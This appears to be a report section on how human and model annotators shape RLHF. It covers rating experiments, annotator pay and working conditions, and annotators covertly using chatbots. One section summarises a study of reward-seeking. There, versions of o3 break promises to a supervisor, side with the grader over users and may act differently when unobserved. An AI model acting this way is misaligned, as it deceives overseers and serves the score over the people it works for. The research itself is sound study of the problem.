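In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) gave suspect labels less weight instead of reversing them. They simulated annotators who preferred the wrong answer three times out of four on questions that often lead people into known errors, such as the gambler's fallacy. A model judge estimated how likely each choice was to reflect a bias, and the higher the estimate, the less the choice counted in training the reward model. The resulting language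 model chose the unbiased answer more often than one trained on the same labels without this correction.

Their method works like the reliability numbers that some reward models assign to annotators, but it assigns a number to each choice. This preserves the good choices of someone who is sometimes biased. It also depends on the judge recognizing bias. For some types of error, the judge's verdicts tended to be backwards, and the researchers had to check them against 20 labeled examples and reverse them. All their questions also had a correct answer, whereas for the painkiller comparison, the judge would first have to decide whether choosing reassurance is a bias.

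*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest experiment of this kind. In it, 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rated responses to prompts about gender for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. The researchers then trained seven models on different selections of the ratings.

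The choice of raters made a small but consistent difference. Models trained on women's ratings scored 3.5 percentage points lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised emotional awareness by 4.9 points, and training on White participants' ratings instead of Black participants' raised it by 4.6.

GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models, and its ratings of emotional awareness may simply be closer to those of liberal and White participants. The scores are therefore not evidence that some groups are better annotators. Black participants had rated the original responses as 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did, so the groups applied different standards. The experiment does not show which model Black participants would have preferred.

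Ali and colleagues also varied how they combined ratings when people disagreed. The table gives the change in the toxicity score compared with an untrained model:

| Ratings used in training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every individual rating | −0.242 |
| The average rating for each response | −0.229 |
| The majority rating | −0.158 |
| The first person's rating only | −0.146 |
| Only ratings on which everyone agreed | −0.039 |

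They conclude that disagreement carries useful information, which majority voting discards. Some of these differences may instead come from the amount of data. People disagreed about 85% of the responses, so the last row uses roughly 260 responses, while the first uses 5,475 ratings. Comparing averages with majority ratings is fairer, because both methods produce at most one label per response. Averaging still did much better, but with about three raters per response and a five-point scale, many responses may have had no majority.

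Toxicity also fell more with finer rating scales, by 0.242 with five points, 0.225 with three and 0.198 with two. The two-point version dropped neutral ratings, so it too had less data.

Overall, the researchers' choices mattered at least as much as who did the rating. Annotators don't choose how their ratings are combined and can't see the effect of that choice, but moving from majority ratings to averages lowered toxicity by 7 points, twice the difference between women's and men's ratings.

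### Models that learn what the grader wants

In the cases so far, the model can pick up a habit without any notion of who is judging it. A more capable model could instead try to work out what its grader rewards and do that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because seeking reward and following the developers' intent produce the same behavior whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended.

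The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what the model believed. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from four stages of one training run, before any safety training. They trained one copy on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts in which the grader rewards finishing a task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. Another copy learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, on a coding task where keeping the promise meant failing. They counted how often it broke its word:

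| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The belief changed the early version's behavior by 16 percentage points and the late version's by 78, so the late version's honesty depended heavily on whether it believed honesty would score well. A test in which models could falsify regulatory reports gave a similar result.

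The experiment also included trivial conflicts, such as whether to put text in single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions of the model sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and even an invented EU law, though the increase was large on some tests and uncertain on others. Behavior changed much less when the grader had no part in the conflict. The experiment shows that beliefs about the grader affect behavior, but it covers a single training run, so it can't establish which part of the training made the model more sensitive to them.

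The grader in these documents was automated, but Højmark and colleagues define a grader broadly enough to include any reward model, whether its labels came from people or from another model. Neither replacing annotators with a model nor hiring better annotators would remove the problem. A reward-seeking model would reassure the woman if crowdworkers who usually choose the reassuring answer had trained the reward model, and warn her if nurses had. In both cases it would be giving the answer that scores well, and its behavior could change once it believed that nobody was grading it.

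### The habits of model labelers

A model judge does not get tired or bored, but it has habits, some of which resemble people's. In Hauptvogel and colleagues' analysis, GPT-4 chose longer responses in both of the datasets it had labeled. Lee and colleagues trained models on PaLM 2's labels and on people's labels for the same pairs, and both sets of labels lengthened the models' summaries about equally.

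Other habits seem more specific to models, such as the overly soothing phrases that appeared in Anthropic's Constitutional AI experiment. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' judge seemed to favor polish over correctness. They did not train a model on its choices, but doing so would teach the model to favor polish, just as training on a preference for agreement teaches sycophancy.

Counts of harmful words are less convincing evidence that human and model annotators differ. Hauptvogel and colleagues counted words from a list of harmful terms. In hh-rlhf, which people labeled, the chosen responses had fewer of them than the rejected ones (616 against 779), while in a dataset labeled by GPT-4 they had more (317 against 238). But Anthropic had asked its crowdworkers to avoid harm, while GPT-4 was rating qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. GPT-4 also chose longer responses, which have more room for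 harmful words. In MT-Bench, which people labeled, the chosen responses also had more harmful words than the rejected ones.

Replacing human annotators with a model judge exchanges one set of habits for another, with some overlap. The new habits may be easier to correct, by rewording the judge's instructions, but they can also be stronger, because no other annotators disagree with a single judge. If 82% of labels favor lists over paragraphs, the Bradley–Terry formula fits best with a score gap of about 1.5, since a larger gap would fit the other 18% too poorly. If a judge prefers lists every time, the reward model can always fit the labels slightly better by widening the gap.

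## Reports from the annotation industry: what people are paid to do

AI companies together pay professionals billions of dollars for training data, even though a label from a capable model costs less than a cent. The work they still pay people to do gives some idea of what they think models cannot do. Dzieza (2026) interviewed more than 30 of these workers for a feature in The Verge. Most asked for pseudonyms because they feared retaliation.

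### Typical tasks and pay

Developers usually buy this work from data companies such as Mercor, Scale AI and Surge AI, which recruit and manage the annotators. One annotator at Mercor, whom Dzieza calls Katya, wrote prompts that a user might type, an ideal response to each, and a detailed rubric defining that response. Each task took several hours, and other annotators reviewed the result. On her next project, she rated what seemed to be real chatbot conversations, many with people in Malaysia and Vietnam practicing English. She judged how well the chatbot followed instructions and whether its tone was appropriate.

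Some annotators write out every step they took to reach an ideal answer, in the style of a chatbot's reasoning, so that a model can learn from them. Others look for "stumpers", requests that make a model fail. In Mercor's "world-building" projects, a team of lawyers, bankers or teachers role-plays an office and produces a hundred or more documents for an invented organization, such as a mining company considering a move into data centers. A second team uses the documents to devise tasks that a model fails, then writes rubrics and ideal answers for them.

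Some of the work is much simpler. A former online tutor listened to short clips of conversation at a tenth of normal speed and marked, to the millisecond, when each person started and stopped speaking. This is labor rather than judgment, because any careful listener would put the marks in nearly the same places. Writing a rubric leaves more room for judgment. In *Rubrics Writer / Auditor*, a job listing for people in arts and design, Mercor asks above all for "your ability to say why something works" and values a portfolio more than a credential.

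Pay varies as much as the tasks do. The table draws on Dzieza's reporting, two job listings (AITraining.jobs' *Geophysics Expert* and Mercor's *Data Annotation Specialist*), and a journalist's account in Nieman Lab of working on Scale AI's Outlier platform. The last row comes from *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 survey of 160 US data workers by AWU-CWA, a union, and TechEquity, an advocacy group.

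| Work | Hourly pay | Hours | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing and reviewing tests of AI models in geophysics | $80–$90 | Not stated | AITraining.jobs |
| "Copywriting", which led Katya to writing prompts, ideal answers and rubrics | From $45, as advertised | Several per task | Dzieza |
| Labeling data with set rubrics and categories | $23–$30 | 20 a week | Mercor |
| Rating real chat histories against a rubric | $17–$20 | Half-hour blocks | Nieman Lab |
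| Tagging the contents of Instagram videos | $21, later $16 | Not stated | Dzieza |
| Search rating, chatbot evaluation, moderation and similar work | $15 (median) | 29 paid hours a week (median) | AWU-CWA and TechEquity |

Specialists can earn far more. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* tracks the rates that platforms advertise to US residents. On December 4, 2026, the median advertised rate for law, medicine and finance was $300 an hour at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners. The category is broad, so the jobs may differ, and annotators can't tell from an advertised rate how many hours of work they will get.

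Unpaid waiting can also lower annotators' hourly earnings. In the US survey, 66% of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid when no tasks were available. Someone who works 29 hours at $15 and waits another eight without pay earns $11.76 per hour at the computer. But AWU-CWA and TechEquity recruited respondents through social media and worker networks, which may have attracted people with complaints.

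### From general annotators to specialists

In 2023, contractors were reviewing answers from Google's Bard chatbot at high speed for as little as $14 an hour, according to a Bloomberg investigation summarized in Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*. Dzieza reports that by early 2025 the industry was worried because this kind of grading had produced chatbots that sounded smart but were too unreliable to be useful. Software was the exception, because a computer can test whether code works. Developers therefore began paying professionals to write criteria that could serve as tests in other fields.

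The clearest case of a developer replacing generalists with specialists is xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. It laid off at least 500 annotators in September 2025, according to a Business Insider story cited by Reuters' *Musk's xAI lays off hundreds of data annotators* (2025). Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees* (2025) reports that the company told workers it no longer needed "most generalist AI tutor positions". That same week, xAI promised to make its specialist team ten times as large, hiring in fields such as medicine and finance.

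The following March, xAI was recruiting bankers, traders and credit analysts, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Hiring Credit Experts, Bankers to Teach Grok Finance* (2026). By June it had paused hiring specialists, according to people with knowledge of the matter cited in Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Pauses Hiring for Specialists to Train Grok Chatbot* (2026). The team still included hundreds of experts. xAI might have paused because it had enough specialists, wanted to save money or had found another way to get the data.

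Scale AI's cuts are harder to interpret. In June 2025, Meta invested $14.3 billion in the company. Within days, OpenAI confirmed that it was ending its work with Scale, although Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (2025) notes that OpenAI had already been reducing that work. In July, Scale cut 200 employees and 500 contractors. Its chief executive said it had expanded too quickly, according to Tom's Hardware's *Scale AI lays off 200 employees*. Scale later closed a team of about a dozen generalists in Dallas and blamed an industry shift toward expert work, as Telecomlive's *ScaleAl, in which Mark Zuckerberg invested $14.3 billion, lays off entire team* reports. Scale had reason to prefer that explanation because it had recently lost a major customer.

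Mercor has grown quickly by supplying professionals. Three 19-year-olds founded it in 2023 to match engineers with technology companies, and it moved into training data after AI developers kept asking for experts. Investors valued it at $10 billion in 2025. By that November it was paying its contractors more than $1.5 million a day, according to Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. These figures would average about $350 per person per week, or less than eight hours' pay at $45 an hour. They are from a few months apart, so the average would be higher if daily payments had grown between them.

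General annotation continues, even at Mercor. About 5,000 people worked on its project to tag Instagram videos for Meta. In November 2025, Mercor ended that project and invited them to do the same job on a new one for $16 an hour instead of $21. Developers seem to have added highly paid specialist work while still buying simple labels in bulk as cheaply as they can.

### What developers' spending can show

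A developer who buys data expects it to be useful, but the purchase isn't evidence that the data improved a model. The price is an even weaker guide to usefulness, because a lawyer who can earn $300 an hour from clients won't rate chatbots for $20, even if her labels would improve the model no more than a crowdworker's. Developers also buy rubrics and difficult questions to test models, and a good test can be worth buying even if nobody trains on it.

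Repeat purchases are better evidence that human data helps. Dzieza describes a common pattern in which a developer finds that its model is weak in chemistry and orders data from chemists through a data company. Work then stops while the developer checks how the first batch affects the model. This is a private test of whether the data helps, and a repeat order suggests that it did. But outsiders don't see the results or know whether the developer also tried data from a model. A canceled project is ambiguous too, since the developer may have enough data or have found a cheaper supplier.

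Stumpers show where models fail, which is not necessarily where judgment matters. One annotator with a master's degree in linguistics wrote rubrics for questions that a model could not answer. Late in 2025, the models started finding the right papers on even the most obscure theories and Indigenous languages he asked about. He went from writing three or four rubrics a week to one at best, and the project ended. His knowledge changed from judgment to labor, in the sense used here, once the models could supply it. The painkiller question might not qualify as a stumper, because both answers state the dose correctly. If so, a developer that buys only stumpers would never pay anyone to weigh the warning against the reassurance.

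Data companies profit from the belief that experts are indispensable. Surge AI advertises Supreme Court litigators and platinum recording artists, and Scale claims more than 700,000 graduates. These claims describe who is available but don't show who produced a particular label or whether the label was any better. Internal documents that Inc. obtained and Futurism summarized suggest that the work can fall far short of the advertising. Scale's "Bulba Experts" program for Google was supposed to employ authorities in their fields, but between March 2023 and April 2024 contributors flooded it with gibberish, false information and reasoning written by GPT, and many were still paid. The controlled comparisons of human and model rubrics are better evidence of the value of experts than advertising or prices, and they showed only small differences on public benchmarks.

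### How much room annotators have for judgment

Many of the annotators Dzieza interviewed described having little freedom to use the expertise that developers may be paying for. Managers gave contradictory instructions. Nearly everyone at Mercor reported that as a project went on, the demands increased, the time allowed shrank and the pay fell. Some of this happens because developers revise their requests, which can make each task take longer than the data company had budgeted for.

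Chris, an annotator who used to draft episodes of a reality television show, said that annotators who asked for guidance might get a picture of a corgi rolling its eyes, with the words "Use your judgment". He took this as a threat, because annotators who judged wrongly could lose their work. Someone in his position is officially allowed to use their own judgment but has a strong incentive to guess what a reviewer will accept.

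Secrecy makes guessing harder. Managers refer to the developer only as "the client", and contracts forbid annotators who discover its name from telling even their colleagues. OpenAI's InstructGPT contractors could ask the researchers about hard cases, but Mercor's annotators often don't know which company to ask. When Mercor restarted the Instagram project at lower pay, it removed the help channels and left the workers without team leaders, so thousands of people had to apply the same instructions with nobody to settle unclear cases.

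Time limits narrow discretion further. Software called Insightful tracked Chris's work to the second, and Mercor could dock his pay for time it classed as unproductive. He began reading instructions with the software switched off, and when he exceeded the target time, he finished the task unpaid. This also makes the project's time records misleading, because a decision that looks quick may reflect unrecorded reading rather than a strong preference.

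The US survey found similar complaints at other companies. More than half of the respondents whose tasks came with an estimated time thought it was often too short to do the work accurately, and 87% regularly received tasks they weren't adequately trained for. Some who rated AI responses were frustrated that they couldn't give detailed feedback that might improve the tool. An annotator with ten minutes for the painkiller comparison might wonder whether the woman has also taken a cold remedy, but an annotator with two minutes may just pick the answer that looks more complete.

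Dividing the tasks also limits what each person can decide. Some annotators write ideal answers and rubrics, while others grade responses against them. If the ideal answer reassures the woman and leaves out the signs of liver damage, a grader who follows it has to mark down a response for including them. The grade will not show whether the grader thought the ideal answer was wrong.

Mercor told Dzieza that many complaints came from people who expected a full-time job from project-based contract work. That may explain some of the anger about canceled projects, but not the contradictory instructions. Three class-action lawsuits allege that the company controls annotators so closely that they are not really independent contractors; courts have not yet settled this. Katya, however, enjoyed her first project, and an anonymous Mercor contractor in Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make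 $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) was delighted with the pay. People with grievances are more likely to talk to reporters and unions, so these accounts cannot show how common the problems are. But people at several companies independently describe rushed work, so that complaint is probably not unique to Mercor.

### Annotators who use chatbots

Time pressure also gives annotators a reason to have a chatbot do the work, though data companies strictly forbid this. A retail expert told Dzieza that Mercor had cut her target time for writing a stumper from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. She switched off the monitoring software and asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to word her prompt so that they could not answer it. She then used another chatbot to make the result sound more human.

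Nobody knows how often commercial annotators use language models to do their work. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) cites the best-known figure, a 2023 estimate by Veselovsky and colleagues that 30–40% of crowdworkers relied on language models to produce text. It also cites a 2025 study in which 34% of participants on Prolific, a platform for recruiting research participants, admitted using them for open-ended questions. These similar figures do not show that usage has stayed level, because the first is an estimate and the second depends on participants' honesty.

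Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowdworkers, 44 had seen signs of language model use. That figure counts researchers who noticed any use, not answers that came from models. Among researchers with more than five years' experience, 60% had seen signs, perhaps because they had run more studies or knew better what to look for. The most common signs were a typical AI style and suspiciously fast work, neither of which is proof. Six of the 44 kept the suspect answers in their data without special treatment. Nine of the 155 people who completed the survey admitted using generative AI to fill in parts of it.

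All these figures concern written answers. A preference label has no writing style that could reveal who made it, so a choice of Answer A looks the same whether it came from a nurse or a chatbot. The person using an account may also not be the one the company screened. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European accounts for AI training platforms, and one of the advertisements shows an Outlier dashboard. If someone buys a nurse's account and labels the painkiller answers, the developer will record those labels as expert opinion.

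Annotators who secretly use chatbots make comparisons between human and model labels less reliable. Suppose annotators working alone agree with a model judge on 70% of pairs. If they take a third of their labels from a chatbot that agrees with the judge 95% of the time, the measured agreement rises to 78%, which makes people look easier to replace than they are. The retraining test is also affected, because a developer that replaces the "human" labels with model labels is partly replacing one model's choices with another's. The error can also go the other way. If some annotators would otherwise have clicked at random, chatbots may improve their labels, and the improvement is credited to people.

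Some of the main experiments avoid this problem. For example, the human labels in Lee and colleagues' comparison predate ChatGPT. We can be less sure about newer datasets. MultiPref's crowdworkers may have used chatbots more than the experts did, which could help explain why Jha's model judges agreed more with the crowdworkers.

Annotators can use chatbots without making their labels worse. The Skywork-Reward-V2 annotators consulted models openly, and their labels were more useful as a result. An annotator who asks a chatbot for the maximum dose of a painkiller saves some labor but still judges the answers. Asking which of the two answers is better leaves the judgment to the chatbot too, and the label does not show which question the annotator asked.

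Better supervision does not have to cost more. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), crowdworkers and local students decided whether "they" referred to one person or several. The researchers discarded the work of 23 of the 41 crowdworkers because of inattention and poor quality, which raised the cost from about $41 to $93 per 100 usable labels. The students' labels cost about $69 per 100. The students were right 80.8% of the time, compared with 68.5% for crowdworkers who described themselves as experts in English, but the student group was too small to rule out chance.
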